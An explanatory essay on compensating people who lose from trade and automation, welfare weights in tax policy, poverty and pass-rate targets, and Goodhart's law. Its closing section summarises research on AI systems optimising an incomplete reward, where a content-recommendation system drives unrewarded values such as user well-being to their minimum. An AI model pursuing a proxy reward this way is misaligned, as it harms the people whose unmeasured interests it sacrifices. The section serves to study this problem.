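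James Sallee's *Pigou Creates Losers* derives a condition of this kind that economists can test with data. The condition relates the size of a policy's efficiency gain to how well the variables in the transfer formula predict people's initial burdens. Sallee mainly applies it to a petrol tax meant to correct for carbon emissions, and concludes that no feasible set of transfers would compensate everyone. That seems plausible, since two households with the same income and number of children may drive very different distances.

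### Dixit and Norman's taxes

Most results on the gains from trade assume lump-sum transfers, meaning payments whose size nobody can affect by changing their behaviour. *Dixit and Norman (1980) Model* (2012), a set of study notes, gives two reasons why such transfers are unrealistic. The government would have to know what each person consumed and what labour or other resources they supplied before trade opened, and people would have an incentive to misreport this information.

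Dixit and Norman, in *The Gains from Free Trade*, argued that ordinary taxes can compensate people who lose from trade. The government sets taxes and subsidies so that households keep paying the old prices and taking home the old wages, while firms buy and sell at the new prices and pay the new wages. Every household can then afford exactly what it bought before, so none is worse off. Nobody has to report a loss, and the choice of price index does not matter, because the prices households pay have not changed.

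Suppose a country of farmers and weavers opens to trade, and the world price of cloth is half the old domestic price. Households want 100 units each of bread and cloth at the old prices.

| | Before trade | After trade |
|---|---|---|
| Price of bread for firms | £1.00 | £1.00 |
| Price of cloth for firms | £1.00 | £0.50 |
| Bread produced | 100 | 120 |
| Cloth produced | 100 | 70 |
| Wages that firms pay to farmers | £100 | £115 |
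| Wages that firms pay to weavers | £100 | £40 |

The government taxes cloth at 50p a unit, which brings the price back to £1 for households and raises £50. It taxes away the farmers' extra £15 and spends £60 to restore the weavers' pay to £100. That leaves a surplus of £5. The country exports 20 units of bread for £20 and imports 30 units of cloth for £15, so the surplus corresponds to real goods.

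A tariff on imported cloth would also keep the price at £1 for households, but domestic firms would get £1 too and keep making 100 units. Under Dixit and Norman's scheme, firms get 50p, so some workers move to making bread, where their output is worth more.

The surplus does not depend on these particular numbers. Let *p*⁰ and *w*⁰ be the old prices and wages, and *p*¹ and *w*¹ the new ones that firms face. Households buy the same goods *c* and supply the same labour *ℓ* as before, because nothing has changed for them. The government's revenue, after subsidies, is

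$$R=(p^0-p^1)\cdot c+(w^1-w^0)\cdot \ell .$$

Three steps show that it cannot be negative.

1. Households used to spend what they earned, so *p*⁰·*c* = *w*⁰·*ℓ*. These two terms cancel, which leaves *R* = *w*¹·*ℓ* − *p*¹·*c*.
2. If competitive firms pay out everything they earn in wages, then *w*¹·*ℓ* equals the value of their new output *x*, and *R* = *p*¹·*x* − *p*¹·*c*. (If some of it goes to owners as profit, the government has to treat profit like another wage.)
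3. Before trade, the country produced *c* with the same labour, so firms could still produce it. They choose *x* because it is worth at least as much at the new prices. Therefore *R* is zero or more.

In the example, *x* is worth £155 at the new prices and *c* is worth £150. The same argument covers automation, because firms that acquire a new machine can still use the old method.

Step 3 also rules out an efficiency loss larger than the gain from trade, which the textbook chapter *Free Trade and the Distribution of Income* warns that redistributive taxes and subsidies may cause. Under Dixit and Norman's taxes, households are no worse off and the government has money left over. When comparing free with restricted trade, Dixit and Norman add the condition that restrictions must not improve the country's terms of trade. A large country might be able to push down the price of its imports by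 buying less, and would lose that advantage under free trade.

This is a very complete specification of "no one's real income falls". It gives a rule for each tax, and the government needs to know only the old and new prices and wages to set them.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

In 1986 Murray Kemp and Henry Wan published counterexamples in which the scheme makes nobody better off. They questioned the assumption that opening to trade will leave the government with a surplus to hand out. If the country above cannot change what it produces, its output and its old consumption are both worth £150 at the new prices, so the surplus is zero. Households could have gained by buying less bread and more of the cheap cloth, but the scheme prevents this by keeping their prices at the old level. Nobody's real income falls, though, so the counterexamples matter much less to a government that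 has only promised to prevent losses than to one that wants some people to gain.

A government with a surplus also needs a way to return it. Cutting the price of a good helps everyone only if nobody sells that good. A household that grows and sells vegetables, for example, loses when vegetables get cheaper. An equal cash payment to every person avoids this problem and still requires no information about individuals.

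Feenstra and Lewis, in *Trade Adjustment Assistance and Pareto Gains From Trade*, drop the assumption that workers can change industries without cost. Dixit and Norman's taxes keep a weaver's take-home pay the same whether or not she changes industries, so she has no reason to pay for retraining or a new home. Production may then stay as it was, leaving no surplus.

Their remedy is to offer the same subsidy to everyone who moves. Suppose there are 60 weavers, and each one who moves into farming adds £50 to the value of output at world prices. Moving costs £10 each for 20 of them, £20 each for another 20, and £60 each for the last 20. If the government offers £20, the first 40 move (the second 20 just break even), output rises by £2,000, and the subsidy costs £800, which leaves £1,200. An offer of £10 would leave £800, and an offer of £60 would lose £600. The government needs to know how many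 people face each cost, but not which people, so nobody can profit from lying about their own cost.

In 2001 David Spector dropped a different assumption, that the government can tax each kind of labour separately. Most tax offices know what a person earns but not what the same skills would have earned before trade opened. Suppose a weaver's pay falls from £500 to £400 a week, and a cleaner has earned £400 all along. An income tax treats them alike, so restoring the weaver's £100 means paying the cleaner £100 too. Somebody on £450 may also cut their hours to qualify. Spector showed that if the government can use only an income tax, trade can make the country worse off by the government's own measure of welfare. This is partly because tax policy can influence the wages of different workers in a closed economy, whereas world prices largely determine them in an open one.

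Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, also rule out separate taxes on each kind of labour, but they let the government tax the firms that new technology affects. A tax on robots leads firms to buy fewer of them, which supports the wages of workers who compete with robots but reduces output. The best tax balances these two effects. Their formulas for it require only a few measurable quantities, chiefly how the technology changes wages at different income levels, rather than a detailed model of the whole economy.

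The resulting taxes are small. Given current US income taxes, MIT's *Should we tax robots?* reports a tax of 1 to 3.7 per cent of a robot's value and 0.03 to 0.11 per cent of the value of imports. An earlier version of the paper adds that the best tax may fall as automation deepens and inequality grows. Rising inequality alone therefore does not justify a higher robot tax.

Costinot and Werning also prove that technological progress always raises overall social welfare, even when the government has only these limited taxes. A worker whose job disappears may still end up poorer under the best possible tax, so their formulas specify a different objective from ensuring that nobody loses.

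All of this assumes that the change raises total income. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes a model in which firms can automate so much that it does not. When a firm replaces workers, its competitors lose some of their customers, but the firm ignores those lost sales. Firms therefore automate more than would maximise their combined profits, which hurts both profits and workers' incomes. A universal basic income or a tax on capital income would not correct the problem, because neither would change a firm's decision to automate. Retraining and giving workers shares correct part of it, but only a tax on automation corrects it fully. If the model is right, the government should limit the damage before it works out whom to compensate.

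### Wage insurance

No government appears to have adopted Dixit and Norman's full set of taxes. Wage insurance, a more modest alternative, pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a new job at lower pay. The authority can check that difference in payroll records.

The United States has tried wage insurance through Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a programme for people who lose their jobs because of international trade. As NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* explains, workers had to be at least 50, and the insurance paid up to half of the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Most versions of the programme also capped the total at $10,000.

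If a worker who used to earn $40,000 a year finds a job at $30,000, the insurance pays her $5,000 a year for two years, or $10,000 in total. If her pay never recovers, she loses $100,000 over ten years, and the insurance replaces a tenth of that.

The insurance pays only half the difference so that this worker has a financial reason to look for a better-paid job. If it covered the whole difference, she would take home $40,000 whether her new job paid $30,000 or $36,000. With half covered, she takes home $35,000 or $38,000. A more generous rule would come closer to the promise that nobody loses, but it would also weaken her reason to keep the loss small.

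Economists have worried that even partial insurance might push people into unsuitable jobs and leave them on low pay when it runs out. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) tested this by linking TAA petitions to Census Bureau records of workers and their employers, then comparing people who were slightly over the age limit of 50 when they lost their jobs with people who were slightly under. These two groups should be very similar apart from their access to wage insurance, whereas people who did and did not receive payments may differ in other ways. According to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, both age groups could get the programme's training and extended unemployment benefits, so the comparison isolates what wage insurance adds.

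Eligible workers were more likely to have a job in the short run, and they earned more in total over the long run, mostly because they spent less time out of work. Hyman and colleagues calculate that the insurance pays for itself even on conservative assumptions, because people who return to work sooner pay more tax and draw less in unemployment benefits.

*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia, used the same age limit and also found an increase in short-run employment. It suggested that wage insurance and TAA's training may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings.

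This is good evidence that wage insurance helps, at least for people of about 50 who lose their jobs to trade. A 30-year-old may respond differently because they have more time to recover from a poor choice of job. The studies also measure average effects on employment and earnings, which can improve while many people still earn far less than they used to. Workers who never find another job lose the most but receive nothing from wage insurance, although other benefits may support them.

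### Plans for losses caused by AI

Robert Litan, an economist at the Brookings Institution, has promoted wage insurance for decades. *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* (Brainard, Warren and Litan, 2005) proposed a programme to protect workers from any structural change, including new technology as well as trade. In *Wage insurance* (2016), Litan observed that President Obama and several leading Republicans already agreed that more people should share in economic growth, so the remaining debate was about how to achieve it. His *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (2026) applied the idea of insurance to workers who lose out when AI disrupts the labour market, and included details and costs.

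Insurance against losses from AI has to define which losses count. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) required the Labor Department to certify that trade had contributed to a layoff. Certifying that AI caused one could be harder, since a firm may cut staff because of AI, weak sales or both, and may not know how much each contributed. Covering every displaced worker avoids having to identify the cause but costs more. Even then, a rule based on previous earnings offers nothing to graduates who cannot find a first job, because they have no earlier wage to insure.

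Jacobs and Imas (2026), two economists at the AI company Google DeepMind, compare a wider range of policies in *Economic Policy for AGI*. They evaluate eleven policies that societies could use if artificial general intelligence (AGI) disrupts the economy. Their criteria are agency and democratic empowerment, welfare and resilience, feasibility, and robustness across different scenarios. A policy could do well on all of these and still leave some people poorer. The DeepMind Institute published the essay on its website and stresses that its essays do not represent Google's official view.

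A DeepMind research paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 labour, welfare and tax policies in an automated evaluation with multiple software agents. Its scenarios range from mild disruption to a theoretical extreme in which the economy no longer needs human labour. It recommends a phased strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy.

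A negative income tax pays people with low incomes and gradually reduces the payment as they earn more. Suppose the payment is $10,000 a year for someone with no earnings and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, reaching zero at $20,000. The table compares this with wage insurance that covers half of a lost wage, ignoring caps and time limits.

| Pay before | Pay now | Loss | Wage insurance | Negative income tax |
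|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| $60,000 | No job | $60,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 | $0 | $4,000 |

The negative income tax specifies a minimum income, a different objective from compensating people for their losses. It requires only a record of current income, so nobody has to prove what they used to earn or why they lost it. It would also still pay people if jobs became scarce, when wage insurance would pay hardly anyone. But it gives nothing to the first worker, who has lost a third of her pay, and $4,000 to the third, who has lost nothing. If a government adopted both policies, the first worker would still be $10,000 a year worse off than before, and the second $50,000.

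## Tax policy by welfare weights: local judgements that form a cycle

A government that cannot compensate everyone has to decide whose gains and losses matter most. Economists express such decisions as welfare weights, where a person's weight is the value that society puts on one more pound for them. The usual method calculates the weights from a social welfare function. If that function is the sum of everyone's well-being, and an extra pound adds twice as much to a cleaner's well-being as to a surgeon's, the cleaner's weight is twice the surgeon's.

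Saez and Stantcheva (2016), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, proposed that the government choose the weights directly, without stating an overall objective. It would base the weights on fairness as well as need and use them to judge small tax reforms.

### Judging a small reform

Write *g*ᵢ for person *i*'s weight, *z*ᵢ for their income, and Δ*T*(*z*ᵢ) for the change in the tax on that income. A small reform that leaves total revenue unchanged is desirable if

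$$\sum_i g_i\,\Delta T(z_i)<0.$$

Suppose the cleaner's weight is 2 and the surgeon's is 1. If £10 of tax moves from the cleaner to the surgeon, the weighted sum of the tax changes is 2 × (−10) + 1 × 10 = −10. The sum is negative, so the reform is desirable. A tax system is locally optimal if no small reform of this kind is desirable.

People may also work more or less when taxes change. The government has to allow for this when it checks that revenue stays the same, but the formula does not need a separate term for it. People have already chosen the earnings that suit them best, so a tiny change in earnings barely affects their own well-being.

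In the working-paper version, Saez and Stantcheva (2013) give several examples of weights:

- **Utilitarian:** the weight is the amount that an extra pound adds to the person's well-being, so it falls as people become better off.
- **Libertarian:** the weight rises with the tax a person pays, on the view that people are entitled to their earnings and become more deserving as the government takes them away.
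- **Poverty alleviation:** the weight is 1 for anyone whose disposable income is below the poverty line and 0 for everyone else.

Saez and Stantcheva consider this flexibility the approach's most important advantage. If taxes had no effect on earnings, a government that maximised total well-being would normally tax all income at 100 per cent and share it out equally, which many people would think unfair. In an online survey of about 1,100 Americans, Saez and Stantcheva asked which of two families most deserved a $1,000 tax break. In one pair, the first family earned $50,000 and paid $15,000 in tax, while the second earned $40,000 and paid $5,000. Both had $35,000 left, so a utilitarian would consider them equally deserving. A libertarian would choose the first because it paid more tax. Across the survey, people took both gross and disposable income into account, which puts their views between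 the utilitarian and libertarian positions.

Another advantage is that economists can keep using their existing tax formulas. The best tax rate on very high incomes, for example, is

$$\tau=\frac{1-G}{1-G+a\,e},$$

where *G* is the average weight of top earners compared with the whole population's, *a* describes how quickly the number of people falls at higher incomes, and *e* measures how strongly earnings respond to tax. Saez and Stantcheva use *a* = 1.5 and *e* = 0.5. Utilitarian weights make *G* almost zero at the top, so the best rate is 57 per cent. They also try weights that count only people whose parents were in the poorer half of the income distribution. About 17 per cent of the highest-paid 1 per cent of Americans come from such families, compared with half of the population, so *G* is about one third and the best rate falls to 47 per cent.

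As long as no weight is negative, a locally optimal system also leaves no small reform that would make everyone better off. Some ways of targeting poverty lack this property. A government that aims only to minimise the money needed to lift everyone to the poverty line may subsidise the wages of the lowest-paid workers to make them work more. Saez and Stantcheva point out that reducing the subsidy could save money and make those workers better off, because they would rather work less. Poverty weights avoid this mistake because the formula counts a reform's effect on people's well-being, not just on their incomes.

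### From small steps to a ranking

In *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies* (2021; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2024), the economist Itai Sher asked what these judgements imply for larger changes.

Sher uses two principles to judge a series of small tax changes. If a government changes its tax system gradually and every step is an improvement, the final system is better than the first. If no step makes the system better or worse, the first and final systems are equally good. Both principles hold for a government that maximises total well-being, because a total that rises at every step ends higher. Sher applies them to any set of weights.

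He calls weights structurally utilitarian if a person's weight can change only when their well-being does. The weights may still differ between people, so a government could give a disabled person a higher weight than somebody else with the same well-being. But if a person starts to earn more and pay more tax, and their well-being stays the same, the government could not increase their weight.

Weights with this structure always come from a social welfare function. It adds up everyone's well-being after converting each person's with a formula that may depend on their characteristics. Sher proved that for weights without this structure, there are always four tax policies that raise the same revenue and form a cycle:

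$$T_0\prec T_1\sim T_2\prec T_3\sim T_0,$$

where ≺ means "is worse than" and ∼ means "is exactly as good as". The three voters' majority cycle came from combining different people's rankings, but this one can arise from a single person's view of fairness. The exact condition depends on an assumption that Saez and Stantcheva also make, that having more money does not by itself change how much people want to earn.

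### A cycle with two taxpayers

Libertarian weights are not structurally utilitarian, and a numerical version of one of Sher's examples shows what goes wrong. Priya and Tom have the same skills and tastes. Earning *z* pounds a week takes effort that each of them values at *z*²/2,000 pounds, and their well-being is their income after tax minus this cost. The tax office can put them on different schedules:

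- **A flat tax of £200.** A person on this schedule earns £1,000 and keeps £800. The effort costs £500, so well-being is 300.
- **A tax of 60 per cent of earnings, minus a credit of £220.** Extra work now pays less, so the person earns only £400, pays £20 and keeps £380. The effort costs £80, so well-being is again 300.

Suppose each person's weight is 1 plus a hundredth of the tax they pay. Someone who pays £200 has a weight of 3, and someone who pays £20 has a weight of 1.2. The four policies below all raise £220.

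| Policy | Priya earns | Priya pays | Tom earns | Tom pays | Priya's well-being | Tom's well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1,000 | £200 | £400 | £20 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | £1,000 | £190 | £400 | £30 | 310 | 290 |
| 3 | £400 | £10 | £1,000 | £210 | 310 | 290 |
| 4 | £400 | £20 | £1,000 | £200 | 300 | 300 |

1. **From policy 1 to policy 2**, the tax office moves £10 of tax from Priya to Tom. Her weight is 3 and his is 1.2, so this is an improvement. It remains one for every pound of the £10, since the weights only move to 2.9 and 1.3.
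2. **From policy 2 to policy 3**, the office gradually swaps their marginal tax rates (the tax on an extra pound of earnings). Each time it raises Priya's rate slightly, it gives her just enough credit to leave her as well off as before, and it makes the opposite changes for Tom. Neither of them gains or loses at any step, so the swap makes no difference, whatever their weights. Revenue stays at £220 throughout if the squares of the two rates always add up to 0.36.
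3. **From policy 3 to policy 4**, the office moves £10 of tax from Tom to Priya. Tom now pays £210 and Priya £10, so their weights are 3.1 and 1.1, and this is an improvement too.
4. **From policy 4 to policy 1**, the office swaps the marginal rates back, which again makes no difference.

Policy 1 is therefore worse than policy 2, which is as good as policy 3, which is worse than policy 4, which is as good as policy 1.

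Poverty weights give the same cycle in reverse. If the poverty line is £400 of disposable income, whoever earns £400 is always below it, with £370 to £390 left after tax, and the other person is always well above it. Moving tax away from the poorer person is an improvement, so policy 3 is better than policy 4, and policy 1 is better than policy 2. Tom counts as poor in policy 1 although he is as well off as Priya, because the weights don't reflect the extra effort behind her income.

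### A program that follows the weights

A program would go round the cycle forever if it went through these reforms in turn and carried out any that were an improvement or made no difference according to the weights. With the libertarian weights, adding up the gains pound by pound gives 17 for the first transfer and 19 for the second. After 100 laps the program would have recorded a total gain of 3,600, but Priya and Tom would be paying the same as at the start.

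It could also make them both poorer. Suppose each transfer costs £2 per person to administer, so the first one cuts Priya's tax by £8 and raises Tom's by £12. With weights of about 3 and 1.2, the gain is about 24 and the loss about 14, so the program still makes the transfer. After a full cycle, both of them pay £4 a week more and get nothing in return.

A program that maximised a fixed total could not go round this cycle, because every step would have to raise the total, yet the last step returns to the starting point. A wider search might also escape the cycle. Charging each person a flat £110 raises the same £220 and gives each a well-being of 390, and no small reform from there is an improvement.

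Real taxpayers differ in what they can earn, and a tax office may have to use one schedule for all of them. Sher's main theorem shows that cycles arise in this setting too. He can no longer keep each person as well off as before in the steps that are supposed to make no difference, so he balances some people's gains against others' losses to make the weighted sum zero. He works through an example with poverty weights, smoothed slightly so that they do not jump at the poverty line.

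### Why the small judgements do not add up

Sher compares welfare weights to the gradient of a function, which gives the function's slope in every direction. Suppose somebody lists the slope at every point on a hillside. A walker who returns to the starting point must have climbed as far as they descended, whatever route they took. If the listed slopes imply a net climb or descent on any such route, no hill could have those slopes.

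Mathematicians call slopes integrable if they all come from one function. Let *p* be the slope in the *x* direction and *q* the slope in the *y* direction. On a region without holes, they come from one smooth function exactly when

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial y}=\frac{\partial q}{\partial x}.$$

In the example, let *x* measure how far the tax office has swapped the marginal rates and *y* how much tax it has moved from Priya to Tom. The swap never makes a difference, so *p* is zero everywhere. If *p* and *q* were the slopes of a single function, that function could not depend on *x*, so *q*, the gain from moving another pound, could not either. But *q* is 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 before the swap and 1.2 − 3 = −1.8 after it. The overall change therefore depends on the path taken, just as a chained price index can rise even when every price has returned to its starting point.

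The problem does not arise with structurally utilitarian weights. The swap does not change either person's well-being, so their weights and *q* stay the same.

### Using the weights only near the current system

One defence of welfare weights is that nobody needs to compare distant tax systems. Saez and Stantcheva acknowledge that their theory is local and cannot rank two local optima. In a set of slides, they argue that in practice policymakers work through reforms without stating and maximising an objective (Saez and Stantcheva, 2014). A finance ministry weighing one small change in one budget may never encounter a cycle.

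Sher replies first that if the current system turns out not to be optimal, the government will want to examine others, and it will need weights for those too. Second, the approach is also meant to explain why one person deserves a higher weight than another. A rule that links weights to tax paid implies comparisons between many systems, and it is reasonable to ask whether those comparisons are consistent.

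The defence is stronger for a single decision than for a program that makes thousands. Freezing the weights at their current values would prevent the cycle but would also remove the idea behind libertarian weights. With Priya's weight fixed at 3 and Tom's at 1.2, moving another pound of tax from her to him would always count as an improvement, even after he paid more than she did.

Estimating weights from surveys raises a similar difficulty. Suppose a respondent has a consistent ranking of tax policies but believes that heavily taxed families deserve more help. Sher points out that libertarian weights cannot represent this person's views correctly. The weights produce a cycle and the respondent's ranking does not, so the two must differ on at least one pair of policies.

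Other researchers infer the weights from tax systems that already exist. Saez and Stantcheva cite work of this kind by Floris Zoutman, Bas Jacobs and Egbert Jongen. The method assumes that the current system is optimal and works backwards to the weights that would make it so. For top earners, the earlier formula becomes

$$G=1-\frac{a\,e\,\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

With the same values of *a* and *e* as before, a top rate of 50 per cent implies that an extra dollar for top earners is worth a quarter as much as one for the average person. A rate of 60 per cent implies a weight of about −0.13, as if the government wanted top earners to be worse off. But on these figures any rate above 57 per cent raises less money than 57 per cent would, so a government that sets 60 per cent has more likely misjudged how people respond to tax.

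The same calculation works for the tax plans in a party's election programme, and could show whether they match the party's stated priorities. But we can't tell from one tax system whether the inferred weights are structurally utilitarian, because that depends on how they would change under a different system.

### Fairness with a consistent ranking

Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet made part of Sher's argument informally in 2018. They wrote that weights on tax changes can fit a consistent ranking that respects people's preferences only if the weights rely on a social welfare function. They also think such functions can express many more ideas of fairness than economists tend to assume, because fairness can guide how we measure and compare people's well-being.

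Their theory of fair taxation begins with two principles. Redistribution is good between people with the same preferences but different skills, but not between people with the same skills but different preferences. No tax system can satisfy both, because the government cannot tell a hard-working person with low skills from a highly skilled one who prefers more free time.

Fleurbaey and Maniquet therefore propose ways to trade off the two principles. One of their criteria gives priority to whichever of the lowest-skilled people get the least from the government. According to Saez and Stantcheva, the resulting system pays the same grant to everyone who earns no more than a full-time worker on the lowest wage. If that worker earns £400 a week, a part-timer on £100 gets the same grant and keeps every extra pound earned up to £400. Above that level, the system sets marginal rates to raise as much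 revenue as possible.

Some ideas of fairness do not fit this framework, including libertarian and socialist principles, which Sher quotes Fleurbaey and Maniquet as naming. In his view, libertarians who compare taxation to theft mean that taxing people is bad in itself, even if other goals sometimes justify it, and not that heavily taxed people should get larger weights. An objective can include this view directly by giving taxation itself a negative value.

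For example, suppose the government adds up Priya's and Tom's well-being and subtracts a thousandth of the square of each person's tax. Policies 1 and 4 then score 559.6, policy 2 scores 563.0 and policy 3 scores 555.8. Every policy has a single score, so there can be no cycle. But policy 2 now beats policy 3, although neither Priya nor Tom cares which of the two they get. Policy 2 would still win if it wasted £3 a week of each person's money, which would make both worse off than under policy 3. Sher accepts this kind of result, arguing that a government that takes libertarian rights seriously must sometimes put them ahead of what people prefer.

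## Counting people above a line: poverty rates and school pass rates

Governments often avoid choosing welfare weights by setting a target for one published number, such as the share of people whose income is below a poverty line. The number is easy to understand, and anyone with the income data can check it. But it may stop being a good measure of the social objective once governments optimise for it.

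### Four households and £20

Suppose the poverty line is £100 a week and four households have £40, £60, £85 and £95. A ministry has £20 to hand out and wants as few poor households as possible. It should give £5 to the household on £95 and £15 to the one on £85, which lifts both to the line and leaves nothing for the two poorest. François Bourguignon and Gary Fields showed in 1990 that, in general, a government with a fixed budget minimises the number of poor people by starting with those just below the line and working downwards until the money runs out.

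A program that could also tax people could go further by taking the poorest household's £40 and giving it to the household on £60. Only one household would then be poor, but it would have no income.

Economists have proposed several measures that take account of how poor people are. The poverty gap averages each household's shortfall as a percentage of the line, counting zero for anyone who isn't poor. In 1976 Sen proposed multiplying the share of households that are poor by a weighted average of their shortfalls. If there are four poor households, the poorest one's shortfall counts four times, the next one's three times, and so on. In 1984 James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke published a family of measures,

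$$P_\alpha=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{poor }i}\left(\frac{z-y_i}{z}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where *z* is the poverty line, *y*ᵢ is a household's income and *n* is the number of households, rich and poor. Setting α to 0 gives the share who are poor, 1 gives the poverty gap, and 2 gives the squared gap, which puts extra weight on large shortfalls.

| Plan | Incomes afterwards (£) | Number poor | Poverty gap | Sen's measure | Squared gap |
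|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40, 60, 85, 95 | 4 | 30% | 39.5% | 13.6% |
| Pay those nearest the line | 40, 60, 100, 100 | 2 | 25% | 26.7% | 13.0% |
| Pay the poorest | 60, 60, 85, 95 | 4 | 25% | 31.5% | 8.6% |
| Tax the poorest as well | 0, 100, 100, 100 | 1 | 25% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

A program that minimised the poverty gap would rank the last three plans equally, because a pound closes a pound of shortfall whoever gets it. The poverty weights in the previous section have the same property. Minimising the squared gap means raising the poorest household until it is level with the next, then raising both together. Bourguignon and Fields found the same pattern for any α above 1.

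Surprisingly, a program minimising Sen's measure would take the last £40 from the poorest household. Sen wanted a measure that gets worse when money moves from a poorer person to a richer one, and his does as long as the number of poor people stays the same. But when people rise above the line, the fall in that number can outweigh the other effects. In 1995 Anthony Shorrocks published a modified version that ranks everyone, not just the poor. The four plans score 41.9, 38.8, 33.1 and 43.8 per cent on it, so paying the poorest gives the best result.

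This doesn't show that the squared gap is the correct measure of poverty. If families with less than £100 couldn't pay their rent and lost their homes, getting two families over the line might well be the best use of £20. But nothing so abrupt happens at most poverty lines, so the squared gap seems safer to minimise. A minister who minimised it in this example, though, would spend the whole budget without changing the published poverty rate.

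### Pupils near the pass mark

American schools faced a similar target under the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001. They were judged largely by the share of pupils who reached a set standard in reading and maths. Suppose the pass mark is 200 and extra tuition adds 10 points to any pupil's score. Tutoring a pupil on 195 adds a pass, but tutoring one on 150 or 230 does not.

*Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) examined whether Chicago's schools responded to this incentive. Illinois already tested fifth-graders before the law took effect, but little depended on the results. Neal and Schanzenbach could therefore compare pupils who took the test in 2002, under the new law, with pupils who took it in 2001 and had done equally well in third grade. They divided the pupils into ten groups by their third-grade scores.

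Reading and maths scores rose noticeably in the middle of the distribution. The bottom fifth of pupils gained little or nothing, and the evidence for the strongest pupils was mixed. Neal and Schanzenbach found much the same after a 1996 reform in which the school district put schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils reached national norms in reading.

Weak pupils may simply be harder to help, which would produce the same pattern without any change in teachers' priorities. But the required standard differed between grades and years, and which pupils gained varied with it. Sixth-graders in 1996 needed only a fairly low score to move up a year, and in that group the benefits extended to weaker pupils. This makes it likely that teachers were concentrating on pupils near the pass mark, although studies of other places have reached mixed conclusions about who gains.

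A school system could reward every pupil's improvement instead of counting passes, much as the poverty gap counts every pound. Teachers would then have a reason to help the pupil on 150, but still no reason to teach anything the test leaves out.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical relationship tends to collapse once policymakers rely on it for control. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the more familiar version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In the poverty example, the count of poor households stays accurate throughout, but the ministry destroys the connection between that count and hardship.

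David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways in which this can happen. Applied to schools, they are:

- **Luck:** the schools with the highest pass rates this year include some that were merely fortunate, so rewarding them partly rewards chance.
- **Extremes:** an hour of test practice a week may help pupils learn, but the relationship need not hold at twenty hours.
- **Causes:** good teaching raises pass rates, but an official can also raise them by lowering the pass mark, which teaches nobody anything.
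- **Gaming:** a school that knows the target can find reasons to exempt its weakest pupils from the test.

### Why a flat wage can be best

Supporters of test-based targets described them as bringing business practices into schools. According to a VoxEU column, this was ironic, because economists at the time were trying to explain why firms rarely tie pay to objective measures. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave one of the best-known explanations in 1991.

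Suppose a teacher can spend time preparing pupils for a test or encouraging their curiosity, which no test measures. She will work 40 hours a week for a flat salary. An hour of either activity is equally tiring, so she does not mind how she divides her time and spends 20 hours on each, as the head teacher asks. If the pupils need both, we might value their education at the product of the hours spent on each, 20 × 20 = 400.

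The school now adds a bonus for test results. An extra hour takes the same effort from the teacher on either task, but only test preparation earns her anything. She will therefore divide her time only if both tasks pay equally at the margin. The school cannot pay for curiosity, so she will work on both only if the bonus is zero. With any positive bonus, she might work 45 hours, but she would spend them all on the test, and the value of the education would be 45 × 0 = 0.

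The school does best with a flat wage here even though test preparation is useful and the school can measure it perfectly. This result depends on the assumptions. A teacher who enjoys encouraging curiosity would not abandon it for a small bonus, and some teachers may do very little without one. Holmström and Milgrom also considered dividing the work between jobs, with one person doing the measurable tasks under strong incentives and another doing the rest for a salary.

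George Baker showed in 1992 that a measure can mislead even when there is only one task. Let *v* be the amount by which a unit of effort raises what the employer wants, and *p* the amount by which it raises the measured result. Both vary from day to day, and the worker knows them before deciding how hard to work. If effort *e* costs the worker *e*²/2, a bonus *b* per unit of measured result leads to effort of *bp*, and the best bonus is

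$$b^*=\frac{E[vp]}{E[p^2]},$$

where *E* means the average over all days.

If effort always raises the goal and the measure by 1 each, the best bonus is 1. If effort raises only the measure on half of the days, still by 1, the best bonus falls to 0.5. This could happen because a teacher can drill pupils in likely exam questions. If drilling raises the measure by 3 on those days, the best bonus falls to 0.1, which is the average of *vp* (0.5) divided by the average of *p*² (5).

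Baker's result implies that before adopting a pass-rate target, an official should check whether the same actions raise both pass rates and learning, because the size of the best bonus depends on this. Even if pupils learn most in schools with high pass rates, that correlation only describes how schools behaved before anyone paid them for passes.

### Rewards that leave something out

Two theoretical papers from 2020 and 2022 address similar questions about AI systems. They predate today's most capable systems, but they concern the reward and do not depend on a particular system's design.

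Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by a list of attributes that a designer values, only some of which the reward includes. Because resources are limited, increasing one attribute eventually requires reducing another. In their main example, a company whose system recommends online content values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely difficult to measure, so the reward includes only revenue and engagement.

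Suppose overall value is the sum of the four attributes, whose squares cannot add up to more than 100. The system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. If it raises the first two together at the expense of the other two, the total climbs to 20 when all four reach 5. The reward keeps rising after that, until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the others are zero. The total is then 14.1, which is less than at the start.

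Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every attribute omitted from the reward ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, and score higher.

The damage in the example is limited because nothing can fall below zero. It has no limit under two conditions:

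1. Pushing any attribute far enough in either direction makes the outcome either unaffordable or worse than any level of value we care to name. Diminishing benefits and rising costs are usually enough to ensure this.
2. At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

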